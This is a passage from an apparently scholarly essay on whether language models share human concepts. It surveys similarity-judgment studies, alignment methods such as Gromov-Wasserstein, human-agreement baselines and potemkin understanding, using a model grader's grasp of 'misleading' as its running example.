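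The record also allows for inferences that hold only until someone adds a further fact. "The answer leaves out the falls" may support "the answer is misleading", but not once we learn that the person asking is a statistician with the trial report open in front of her. Each inference in a chain can also be good even though the inference from the first sentence to the last is not. Classical logic allows neither, but both are common in ordinary reasoning.

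Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from, with an expert who had co-edited the family of standards that includes it. The system extracted ten commitments and raised seven challenges. In one, it asked whether an activity could be instantaneous, because the passage describes an activity as something that occurs over time. The expert replied that activities last for a while and that events are instantaneous, and the system recorded this as following from the original commitment. The session ended with 19 commitments and nine implications. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that other researchers had reconstructed from the working group's records, which included 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. That is good coverage for one session, but the expert already knew those problems well, and Allen presents the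 case as a demonstration, not an evaluation.

Allen also reports structural findings, such as that 34 inferences from one design decision to another all fail. These findings need caution because the formal record counts an inference as failing unless it is in I or is trivial, with the same sentence on both sides. Of the 342 possible inferences from one of the 19 commitments to another, the expert had endorsed nine. When the program reports that an inference fails, the expert may have rejected it, or the question may never have come up.

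That difference is essential for comparing graders. We learn more about the human grader's concept from her refusal to infer "contains a false statement" from "misleading" than from most of the inferences she accepts. A tester would need to record separately the inferences the grader accepted, those she contested and those nobody raised, but Allen's formal record can include only the accepted ones.

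Allen also acknowledges that the language model may have blind spots. The expert can reject a bad suggestion, but a good one that the model never makes will be missed. If the model equates "misleading" with "false", for example, its challenges won't cover omissions. Conversely, a model that takes the expert's place may give way whenever it is challenged, so that the record shows the challenger's inferences instead. Allen has not yet tested whether two experts on the same subject produce comparable records. An easy improvement would be to run a separate dialogue with each grader, pool the tensions that came up, and present the full list to both.

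### Judgments of similarity and lists of features

Psychologists usually ask for much less. Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. Each person got one target. Someone given "finch", for example, chose whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to it, and did the same for every pair of nine other animals. They represented that person's concept of a finch as the resulting string of 36 choices.

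Everyone saw each pair twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. Without such a figure, we couldn't tell whether two people had different concepts or were just answering inconsistently. Marti and colleagues used it in a statistical model that groups people by their choices. The model assumes that two people in the same group agree on about 88 per cent of questions. Before the answers are taken into account, it gives a higher probability to having fewer groups. For four people, one group of four starts out six times as likely as any particular division into two pairs.

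In a second experiment, one group of people freely listed features of the animals and politicians, and another group rated whether each feature applied to each item, such as whether a penguin is "majestic". Free listing helps with choosing questions, because the researchers don't have to guess what people associate with penguins.

Both tasks would work for "misleading". The graders could read an answer claiming that nobody in the trial had side effects, then judge whether it is more like the true but selective answer about the pill or a complete answer that gets the year of approval wrong. We'd expect the human grader to choose the selective one. A model that sorts answers by whether they contain false statements would choose the one with the wrong year.

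Fodor and Lepore's complaint about unspecified respects applies here too. A grader might choose the selective answer because it is about the same length. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that neither task captures everything people know about an animal, but they reply that different answers still show an underlying difference. Their reply is fair, since they were looking for variation. It doesn't help someone looking for a match, because two people can give the same 36 answers for different reasons. Even a reliable difference may be in people's conceptions rather than their concepts.

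*Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) reports that people differ from one another in stable ways both when they judge a concept's examples and when they judge its features. According to the paper, earlier work found that two people who agreed about the examples were not especially likely to agree about the features. Hampton's two further studies did find a correspondence between the two sets of differences, but only under certain conditions. A tester who cares about inferences should therefore not assume that ratings of examples can replace questions about features, which are fairly close to inferences.

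### Comparing whole structures

Another approach is to compare the pattern the answers make rather than the individual answers, as Laakso and Cottrell did with the distances inside two neural networks. Here, a person's distances, which usually come from similarity judgments, are compared with a model's. The model's distances can also come from judgments, but they often come from vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words or passages internally.

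The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |u| is the length of the vector u. Grindrod and colleagues give made-up counts of "paws", "bark" and "wing", which are (50, 77, 3) for "dog" and (48, 4, 2) for "cat". The cosine is 0.61, but it rises to more than 0.999 if we drop the counts for "bark". So if a few coordinates in a model's vectors are much bigger than the others, cosine similarity will mostly reflect those few.

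The methods for comparing patterns are easiest to follow on a small case. Take four answers about the sleeping pill:

- *Falsehood* claims that nobody had side effects.
- *Omission* consists of the three true sentences.
- *Slip* is complete but gets the year of approval wrong.
- *Full* is complete and accurate.

Suppose the person and the model both arrange the answers in a rectangle, with one side for whether an answer would mislead a reader and the other for whether it contains a false statement. The person makes the first side three times as long as the second, and the model does the reverse. The invented distances are as follows.

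| Pair of answers | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood and Omission | 1 | 3 |
| Slip and Full | 1 | 3 |
| Falsehood and Slip | 3 | 1 |
| Omission and Full | 3 | 1 |
| Falsehood and Full | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Omission and Slip | 3.16 | 3.16 |

**Representational similarity analysis** is the simplest comparison. We take the two columns of distances and correlate them:

similarity = corr(Dᴾ(i, j), Dᴹ(i, j)), over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items

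Dᴾ(i, j) is the person's distance between items i and j, and Dᴹ(i, j) is the model's.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between our two columns is −0.38, which suggests that the person and the model treat the answers in nearly opposite ways. Many researchers prefer a rank (Spearman) correlation, which uses only the order of the distances and is +0.5 here. It is higher because both users put the same two pairs furthest apart, and ranking gives this agreement more weight by ignoring how little 3.16 exceeds 3. Both calculations are correct, but a paper that reported only one of them would mislead readers about how robust the result was.

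Easy distinctions can also hide disagreement about the ones we care about. If we add four answers about income tax, of the same four types and with the same distances among themselves, and both users put every tax answer at a distance of 10 from every answer about the pill, the Pearson correlation over all 28 pairs is 0.96. Nearly all of that comes from both users separating the two topics. The person and the model still differ as much as before on what makes two answers on the same topic alike. A tester should therefore calculate the correlation within each topic as well as across the whole set.

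**Procrustes alignment** compares positions. It is named after the bandit in Greek myth who made his guests fit his bed, although the version here is gentler and only allows turning and flipping. Centre both sets of points on zero, and write the person's coordinates as the rows of a table X and the model's as the rows of Y. Then find

min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖², where QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q lets it rotate or reflect the points but not stretch them. We choose the Q that minimises the sum of the squared distances that then remain between matching points. In our example, not rotating the points at all gives the smallest sum, which is 8. The squared distances of all eight points from the centre add up to 20, so one natural score is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

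With real models, even unrelated sets of vectors can fit closely. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost all nearly at right angles to one another, so if they also have similar lengths, a rotation can align fifty of them almost exactly with another fifty such vectors. If stretching is also allowed, some linear map will send any fifty independent vectors exactly onto any fifty targets. One standard precaution is to find the best rotation using some of the items and measure the fit on others. Another is to shuffle the items, so that the person's *Slip* is paired with the model's *Full*, for example, and check that the real pairing fits much better than the shuffled ones.

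Both methods need to know which item is which. **Gromov-Wasserstein alignment** does not. It uses only the distances inside each system and searches for the pairing that makes them agree best:

GW = min over T of Σ (Dᴾ(i, k) − Dᴹ(j, l))² · T(i, j) · T(k, l)

The sum runs over all i and k among the person's items and all j and l among the model's. T(i, j) is how much of the person's item i is matched to the model's item j, and each row and column of T must add up to 1/n. If a pairing matches i to j and k to l, it adds a penalty to the sum whenever the person's distance from i to k differs from the model's distance from j to l. Afterwards, the tester looks at the labels and counts how many of the person's items were paired with the same item in the model's set.

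This is the closest we have to an answer to Field's doubt. The tester doesn't have to assume that your "dog" corresponds to mine, because she can check whether the alignment pairs them without being given the match. With ten animals there are more than 3.6 million one-to-one pairings, so getting the right one by luck is very unlikely.

On our four answers, the minimum is 0, a perfect score, because the two rectangles have the same shape. But they fit only if the alignment mismatches answers, for example by pairing the person's *Omission* with the model's *Slip*. (Other pairings fit equally well, since a rectangle looks the same after half a turn, but none gets more than two answers right.) Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the person and the model organise the answers identically. The pairing shows that containing a false statement has the place in the model's arrangement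 that misleading the reader has in the person's, which is the confusion the developer needed to find.

The same few points have given us −0.38, 0.5, 0.6 and a perfect match, depending on what was held fixed. It can be the sizes of distances, their order, the positions up to a rotation, or only the overall shape, and a reader of such studies needs to know which. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is also hard to compute. Large sets have too many pairings to check, so programs start with one pairing and improve it step by step, and they can get stuck on a poor one. Researchers therefore have to start the search from many places, and a failure to find a match doesn't prove that there isn't one.

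### From geometry to inference

All of these methods compare geometric structure, while conceptual role semantics is about inference. Piantadosi and Hill connect the two by arguing, as Millière and Buckner describe it, that the meanings of words in a language model depend on the "intrinsic geometry" of its vector space, which includes distances, angles and how vectors shift with context. Piantadosi and Hill's evidence includes correlations between this geometry and people's ratings of how words are related.

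Millière and Buckner caution that conceptual roles, as Block and others understood them, involve complex patterns of inference in something like a mental theory. They think it is debatable whether similarity between vectors is enough to capture these patterns. One reason to share their doubt is that distance is symmetric and implication usually isn't. "He drowned" implies "he died", but not the other way round, whereas the distance between "drowned" and "died" is the same in both directions.

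A supporter of Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a vector space represents more than how near words are to each other. In word2vec, starting at "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads to a point near "queen". If the step from one word to another can encode a difference of sex, perhaps another step could encode implication. That is possible, but a researcher who found such a step would still have to show that the model uses it to draw inferences, and not just that she could.

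To find out, she can change the representation and watch what happens. Let h be the vector for a passage at some stage of the model's processing. She averages h over many misleading answers, averages it over many answers that aren't misleading, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. Then she replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the size of the push. She lets the model carry on from there and measures how much more or less likely each conclusion y has become, P(y | h′) − P(y | h).

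Block's account of "if" suggests what to look for. He imagines a thinker with an inner sentence that means "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". When she also has "Felix is a cat", she tends to add "Felix is an animal". When she also has "Felix is not an animal", she tends to reject "Felix is a cat". When she wonders whether Felix is an animal, she tends to check whether he is a cat. Likewise, if v carries the concept *misleading*, pushing the model's activity along v should make it predict that readers will be misinformed and deduct marks. Evidence that readers understood correctly should weaken the model's activity along v. A question about whether readers will be misinformed should lead the model to check the answer for omissions.

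Pushing along v will probably also change other things, perhaps the length or tone of what the model writes. Block's conceptual roles leave out effects unrelated to content, so the researcher should decide which effects count before she sees the results.

She also has to choose the examples used to find v carefully. If nearly all her misleading examples contain false statements, v will mostly be a direction for falsehood, and the experiment will repeat the confusion between misleading and false that it was meant to detect. Comparing selective truths with complete ones would be better. A very large push along v can put the model into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it normally reasons. If removing v changes nothing, the model may still store the same information elsewhere.

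The biggest limitation for our purposes is that nobody can do this to the human grader. To compare the two graders, the tester has to change something she can change for both, most obviously the text. She can add the missing sentence about falls to the pill answer, then ask both graders again for their labels and for everything they infer from those labels. This doesn't show what happens inside the model, but it lets her compare line by line how each grader's answers changed.

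## How closely do people match one another, and how closely do models match people?

In the invented table of questions about "misleading", the person's answers and the model's differed by 0.23 on average. Any comparison between a model and people needs a human baseline, which is how far people agree with one another on the same task. Without one, we can't say whether 0.23 is a lot. Suppose two nurses who rate medical advice give the same label 75 times in 100. A model that agrees with each of them 74 times in 100 is doing about as well as a third nurse probably would, and a developer who requires 95 is asking for more agreement than the two nurses have with each other.

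### How far do two people agree?

Marti and colleagues measured how closely people match one another by asking similarity questions, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch (the target). People repeated their own answers 88 per cent of the time, but agreement between people who got the same target averaged 50 per cent and ranged from 33 to 62 per cent depending on the target. They conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree on a typical question as to agree.

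That conclusion doesn't quite fit the arithmetic. Each question had two possible answers. If a share p of people choose one of them, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest, at 0.5, when people split evenly. So no target could have averaged 33 per cent, and an overall average of 50 would require an even split on nearly every question, including whether a penguin or a whale is more like a finch. The 50 per cent must measure something stricter than how often two people give the same answer. If it includes a correction for agreement by chance, it would correspond to people giving the same answer about 75 per cent of the time. People would still agree with one another less than with themselves, but the gap would be 13 percentage points rather than 38.

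The main analysis estimates how many distinct patterns of answers there are among the roughly ninety people who got the same target, without using the 50 per cent figure. It uses a method called a Chinese restaurant process. A program starts with everyone in one group, then goes through the people one at a time and randomly reassigns each of them. A person is more likely to join a group that is large or whose members gave similar answers. The program can also start a new group, but the chance of that is only about 1 in 90 before it takes the answers into account.

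Two people who belong in the same group should agree on about 32 of the 36 questions, since 88 per cent of 36 is 31.7. They would agree on 24 or fewer less than once in a thousand times, so a pair with so little agreement will usually end up in different groups. After several hundred rounds the groups have settled, and each represents one version of the concept.

Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 versions of the concept for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. These counts alone could exaggerate the differences between people, because ten versions might include one held by eighty people and nine held by one or two each. So they also worked out how likely two random people are to share a version. The chance was about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. Even at 33 per cent, no more than about 57 per cent of people can hold the most common version (0.57²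 is roughly 0.33), so none of the ten politicians had a version that nearly everyone shared.

Some versions of a concept probably didn't turn up among ninety people. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to trap. If an ecologist catches many species only once, there are probably others that she hasn't caught at all. If f₁ versions are each held by one person in the sample and f₂ are each held by two, the basic formula adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of versions found. For example, if a sample has ten versions, four held by one person each and two held by two people each, the estimate is fourteen. A refined formula gave estimates of roughly 5 to 50 versions of each concept in the population.

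People had little idea how many others shared their answers. On every question, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80 per cent, and their guesses rose only when agreement was higher than that. Even people who were almost alone in their answer typically thought that most others shared it. So a developer who wants to know whether graders use a word the same way has to compare their answers, because asking them whether they agree won't tell her much.

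### Different concepts or different conceptions?

Most of the tables look more like different conceptions, though Marti and colleagues describe them as different concepts and even as different word meanings. Asked whether an eagle or a chicken is more like a finch, someone who thinks about flight will choose the eagle, and someone who thinks about size or diet will choose the chicken. Both would probably point to the same birds in an aviary, and both would accept correction from a field guide. They also agree that eagles fly better and that chickens eat seeds. If we used Chalmers's method to find out what they disagree about, we would forbid the word "similar", not "finch".

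In the second experiment, a thousand people judged whether each of 105 features applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. The number of tables was similar to that in the first experiment (6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians). Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they split over whether he is interesting, though people who disagree about that still have the same man in mind.

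Marti and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may lie in what people mean by "interesting". They add that on several theories of concepts, including conceptual role theories, the meaning of "Trump" depends on related words such as "interesting" anyway. But that follows only if nearly every inference counts towards a word's meaning, and on theories of that kind it is already hard to explain how two people can disagree about Trump.

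Some of the tables may not reflect different conceptions. A person might decide at the start to use a shortcut, such as comparing all the animals by size. She would then repeat her answers reliably and end up at a table with others who did the same. Everyone gave both sets of answers in one sitting, so the 88 per cent doesn't show whether they would answer the same way a month later. With a lower figure, the program could put people who disagree more at the same table, and it would probably find fewer tables.

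On the other hand, the experiment may have missed a lot of variation. It used ten common animals and ten famous politicians, and all the participants lived in the United States. Marti and colleagues expect that more questions, or questions about odder cases, would reveal more versions of each concept. Even so, that variation would not show that people have trouble talking to each other about finches. If a model's similarity judgments differ from one person's by about as much as another person's do, that difference is no reason to think the model lacks the concept.

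### One model, several tasks

A person's answers about a finch would tell us little about her concept if they changed completely when we asked in another way. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested for this in people and in models. They used the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as "anvil", "chisel", "caiman" and "toad", and three tasks:

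- listing features of each item, and then checking which features applied to which items
- choosing which of two items was more similar to a third
- rating how similar two items were on a scale from 1 to 7

Different people did each task. Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed the features years earlier, while Americans did the other two tasks in English. From each task's results, Suresh and colleagues arranged the 30 items in a space, then calculated how much of the variation in distances between items one arrangement shared with another. They did the same with GPT-3, then one of the strongest models.

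| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

GPT-3 also resembled people more on some tasks than on others. Its feature lists shared 89 per cent of their variation with people's, its choices 80 per cent, and its ratings only 51 per cent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of conceptual knowledge that they use in every task. A language model may have no such core, because it computes a vector for each word from the words around it. When the researchers had some of the models reason step by step before answering, the answers moved closer to people's, but only some of these models became more consistent across tasks.

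The table supports a slightly milder conclusion than the title. GPT-3's features and choices agreed with each other as well as people's choices and ratings did, and most of its inconsistency came from the ratings. The human figures also come from data averaged over many people, which removes individual quirks, so one Belgian student might have been much less consistent across the three tasks. And since half the items were tools and half were reptiles or amphibians, any two arrangements that separate the tools from the animals will share a good deal of variation, just as separating tax answers from pill answers raised the correlation in the earlier example.

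A similar difference between tasks appears in models much newer than GPT-3. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In one task, a model listed the first four properties, situations or associations that came up for a word. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and mere verbal associations.

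Chlapanis and colleagues calculated how often each word's answers fell into each category, and correlated the models' figures with people's across 293 words. The best model reached 0.37, whereas two groups of people would have correlated at about 0.97. All the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and bigger models did no better. People responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may explain some of the gap. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result (0.33 at best, against 0.91 for people). Sorting three models' answers by hand, instead of with another model, also made almost no difference.

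The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words numerically on a named dimension. People had rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on how strongly each related to emotion, colour, morality and eleven other dimensions. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a human baseline of about 0.89, and bigger models did better.

So models can connect a word with emotion when asked about emotion, but they are much less likely than people to mention emotion unprompted. This supports the earlier worry that a questionnaire can make a model grader seem better at noticing omissions than it is when grading.

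### What can a model learn from text?

How well a model matches people also depends on which aspect of a concept researchers ask about. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, models from 2022 and 2023. The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven were about qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is, six were about the senses (for example, how much people experience a flower by smelling it), and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

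The models' ratings correlated with average human ratings at more than 0.5 on most of the first seven dimensions, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness. Correlations for the senses and for bodily actions were significantly weaker. Controlling for concreteness left this pattern almost unchanged, so it was not due to differences in how many concrete words the lists contained.

Xu, Peng and colleagues also calculated how strongly each person's ratings correlated with each other person's, and how strongly the ratings from each run of a model correlated with each person's. In 16 of the 28 combinations of a model and one of the seven non-sensory dimensions, they found no evidence that the model matched people less closely than people matched one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six involved GPT-4.

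GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely connected with vision. How closely a dimension was connected with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across dimensions, and for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. This fits the idea that training on images helps a model acquire human-like concepts of the things shown. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the effects.

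A larger comparison found no benefit from training on pictures. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects, such as which of two things was more similar to a banjo. They used each model's answers to map the similarities between the objects, then compared the map with one based on the choices of 12,340 people. Training on pictures made no difference when considered alone, and was associated with slightly worse agreement after they accounted for the models' other properties. This result is uncertain because few of the 77 models had trained on pictures.

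Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to do what users ask, was the best predictor of agreement with people. Bigger models also agreed more with people, but size did not improve the prediction once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for instruction tuning and the other properties. In a later version of the study they added GPT-5.4, which agreed with people less than several open models that scored much lower on standard tests of ability. FastText, a simple program that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well. So a model can become much more capable without its similarity judgments becoming more like ours. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (June 2026) reported a comparable result for five models and 20 people who rated 766 words. GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 were all closer to people than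 GPT-3.5 was, but size explained only about 16 per cent of the differences, and the improvement varied from one dimension to another.

These studies all relied on models' answers when asked to compare or rate things. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, instead studied the vectors inside models that had learned only to predict the next token. They mainly used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave it a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to produce the word. It produced exactly the right word 80 per cent of the time with one worked example and 89 per cent of the time with 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends.

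The researchers also gave the model a single misleading example, which paired a description with a random string of letters. When the question repeated that description, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples about other concepts, it gave the right word more often. Those examples changed its answer for this concept, so it was not simply looking up descriptions in a list.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues then took the vector that the model had formed just before it produced each word, and used the distances between vectors to predict human judgments:

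- On a standard list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the distances correlated with the ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText.
- They predicted people's ratings of things on particular scales, such as animals for speed, with correlations above 0.5 in 48 of 52 cases.
- When people had picked the odd one out of three objects, they predicted the choice 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68 per cent.

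On the last of these, the model's score was a little over halfway from guessing to the human limit. It did worst where people seemed to have chosen by colour or texture, as we would expect, since the people had seen pictures of the objects and the model had learned about them only from text. FastText scored 43 per cent, well below the model, although it had done well against the same body of human judgments in the study by Studdiford and colleagues. That study compared whole arrangements of objects instead of single choices, so whether even a simple program resembles people can depend on the measure.

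Xu, Zhang and colleagues relate their results to conceptual role semantics. Others had argued that language models might have meanings in this sense, but lacked evidence that predicting words can lead a model to the right conceptual roles. Xu, Zhang and colleagues think their results supply that evidence. The results do show that much of the structure in human similarity judgments can be recovered from text, which was far from obvious a few years ago. But the relations the team measured are distances, which can't show which way an implication runs. The team also points out that a model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

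### Matching colours without their names

Colour is a hard case for a system that learns from text, and a good one for testing how much a correlation can hide. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) used ratings of how different 93 colours look from one another, given by 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, but received only six-character codes specifying how much red, green and blue each colour contains.

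For comparison, the researchers used two formulas that calculate the difference between colours without any learning. One measures the distance between their red, green and blue (RGB) values, and the other uses LAB, a system designed to reflect how different two colours look to people. They correlated each set of differences with the average ratings of people with ordinary vision. Then they paired the colours without labels, using Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, and kept the best result of 500 searches.

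| Compared with people who have ordinary colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours paired correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would pair about one colour correctly. GPT-4's correlations were only slightly higher than a formula's, but nearly all of its colours could be matched to people's without labels, while the formula's could not. So a correlation of about 0.7 can occur whether the structures match closely or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from a study that reports only the correlation.

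The number of correct pairs can also mislead because it counts near misses as errors. GPT-3.5 paired only 11 colours correctly, but it matched many of the others to a similar colour, while the LAB pairings were mostly far off. The row for colour-blind people is even easier to misread. They matched other people scarcely better than the formulas did, yet they know that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and they can usually talk about red things with anyone. It would be odd to conclude that they lack the concept of red. In their case, the test detects a difference in how colours look to them, and two people can use a word to refer to the same things despite that difference.

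GPT-4's success may partly reflect a shared culture, since the ratings came from English speakers and GPT-4 had probably learned mostly from English text. The version of GPT-4 that was shown patches of colour also matched people slightly less well than the version that was given colour codes. Success with colours doesn't seem to extend to everything connected with the senses. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) found a structure in human imagination that recurred across populations but did not appear in any of the language models it tested, even though the models did well at judging sensory similarity.

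### Matching an average person

Nearly all of these studies compare a model with an average of many people, and a model can match that average better than any one person does. Suppose that 60 of a developer's 100 graders call an answer "misleading" if it would leave readers with a false picture of the pill, and the other 40 call it "misleading" if it contains a false statement. All 100 rate four answers from the earlier example, with 1 for "misleading" and 0 for "not misleading".

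| Answer | The 60 graders | The 40 graders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that nobody had side effects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three true sentences that leave out the falls | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Complete, but gets the year of approval wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Complete and accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that outputs the numbers in the last column correlates perfectly with the average. It correlates at 0.83 with each of the 60 graders and at 0.55 with each of the 40, while graders from different groups correlate at 0 with each other. Averaged over everyone, the correlation is 0.72 between the model and a person, and 0.52 between two people. By that comparison, the model matches people better than they match one another, even though none of the graders uses "misleading" as the model does.

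If any two people's ratings correlate at about r and their differences are unsystematic, the average of a large group's ratings correlates with each member's at about √r, which is higher than r unless r is 0 or 1. This probably explains why, in the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings were closer to individual people's ratings than other people's were on six of the seven non-sensory dimensions. GPT-4 had learned from text by an enormous number of writers, and it seems to have given something like their typical answer.

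Averaging affects human baselines too. The averages of two groups of k people each correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two people's answers correlate at r = 0.5, the averages of two groups of thirty people correlate at 0.97. So the human baseline of 0.97 that Chlapanis and colleagues give for listing properties may only reflect how many people contributed, and doesn't show that any two people's lists were nearly the same. Under these assumptions, a single person would correlate with a group's average at about 0.7. The best model's 0.37 would still be low, but its gap from 0.7 is roughly half its gap from 0.97.

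Averages hide disagreement between people, so researchers have also tested whether a model can reproduce it. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, repeated the task about animals and politicians with small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. To imitate 1,800 participants, they repeatedly told a model that it was a different person, giving details such as age, job and home town. In other conditions they made its choice of words more random, or started the prompt with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, sometimes with the words scrambled. They then looked for tables as Marti and colleagues had.

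The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as much as real people do, but their disagreement was mostly noise. Their answers rarely fell into distinct groups, whereas real people tend to disagree in ways that others share. Only a few models came near the human level of diversity on this task, and none did on a second task, which asked for the colour people associate with a word. The models' answers also did not vary more for politicians than for animals, a difference that is one of the clearest patterns in the human data. Scrambled sentences added more variety than the descriptions of people did.

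Murthy and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. Models generally showed less variety after this training. All these models were small even for 2024, and bigger ones may do better. But newer models also show signs of uniformity. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A developer who checks her model grader against another company's model could therefore see high agreement that has little to do with how people use the word.

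A high correlation with the average shows that a model can predict what people typically say, which is enough for some purposes, such as choosing words of similar difficulty for a reading test. It is weaker evidence about a concept like "misleading", where the average may combine two uses. The developer in the example could check this by looking at the individual ratings of the answers that people disagreed about. If the model's ratings match those of the 60 graders on the three true sentences, they should also match on the wrong year. Ratings of 0.6 and 0.4 don't match those of any individual grader.

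## Do models use the concepts they can define?

Suppose the developer asks her model grader what "misleading" means and gets this definition: a text is misleading if it leaves readers with a false belief, even when every sentence in it is true. If a new human grader gave that definition, the developer would probably let them start work. But the model may still rate the answer about the sleeping pill "not misleading."

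In conceptual role semantics, a definition is only one part of a concept's role. Someone who has the concept should also recognise examples of it, produce new ones and draw conclusions from it. These abilities usually go together in people, so a teacher can ask for a definition and assume much of the rest. A developer has to test whether she can do the same with a model.

### Why short tests work for people

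Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from a theory of why exams work. They treat a way of understanding a concept as a way of sorting strings of text into valid and invalid uses of it, and call each such sorting an interpretation:

f: X → {0, 1}

An interpretation of a concept is a function f on X, the set of all strings relevant to the concept, where f(x) is 1 if the string x counts as a valid use. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. For "haiku", f\* requires lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line should have eight syllables has a different f.

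Nobody can compare f with f\* on every possible poem. But people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, and they do so systematically, so the person who expects eight syllables will get all her haiku wrong in the same way. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

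So a person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must have the correct interpretation.

The answers about the sleeping pill give an example. Suppose the only mistake people make about "misleading" is to think it means "contains a false statement". Then the three true sentences that leave out the falls are a keystone by themselves, because anyone who calls them misleading isn't making that mistake. Suppose a model calls an answer misleading whenever it has fewer than four sentences. The model passes this test, but it would also call a complete and accurate two-sentence answer misleading. People don't make that mistake, so nobody writing an exam for people would think to check for it.

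Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. A model has it if it gets a whole keystone right and yet f ≠ f\*. They show that keystones are valid tests for models if models can have exactly the interpretations that people can. A weaker condition is enough, since a keystone works as long as every wrong interpretation a model might have differs from f\* somewhere on the keystone. But nobody has a list of the ways models go wrong, so we can't assume that an exam written for people meets even the weaker condition.

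### Defining and using 32 concepts

To find out how common the problem is, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, such as zero-sum games, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept and then had to use it in three ways:

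- classifying, or deciding whether an example was a true instance
- generating, or producing an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity"
- editing, or changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one

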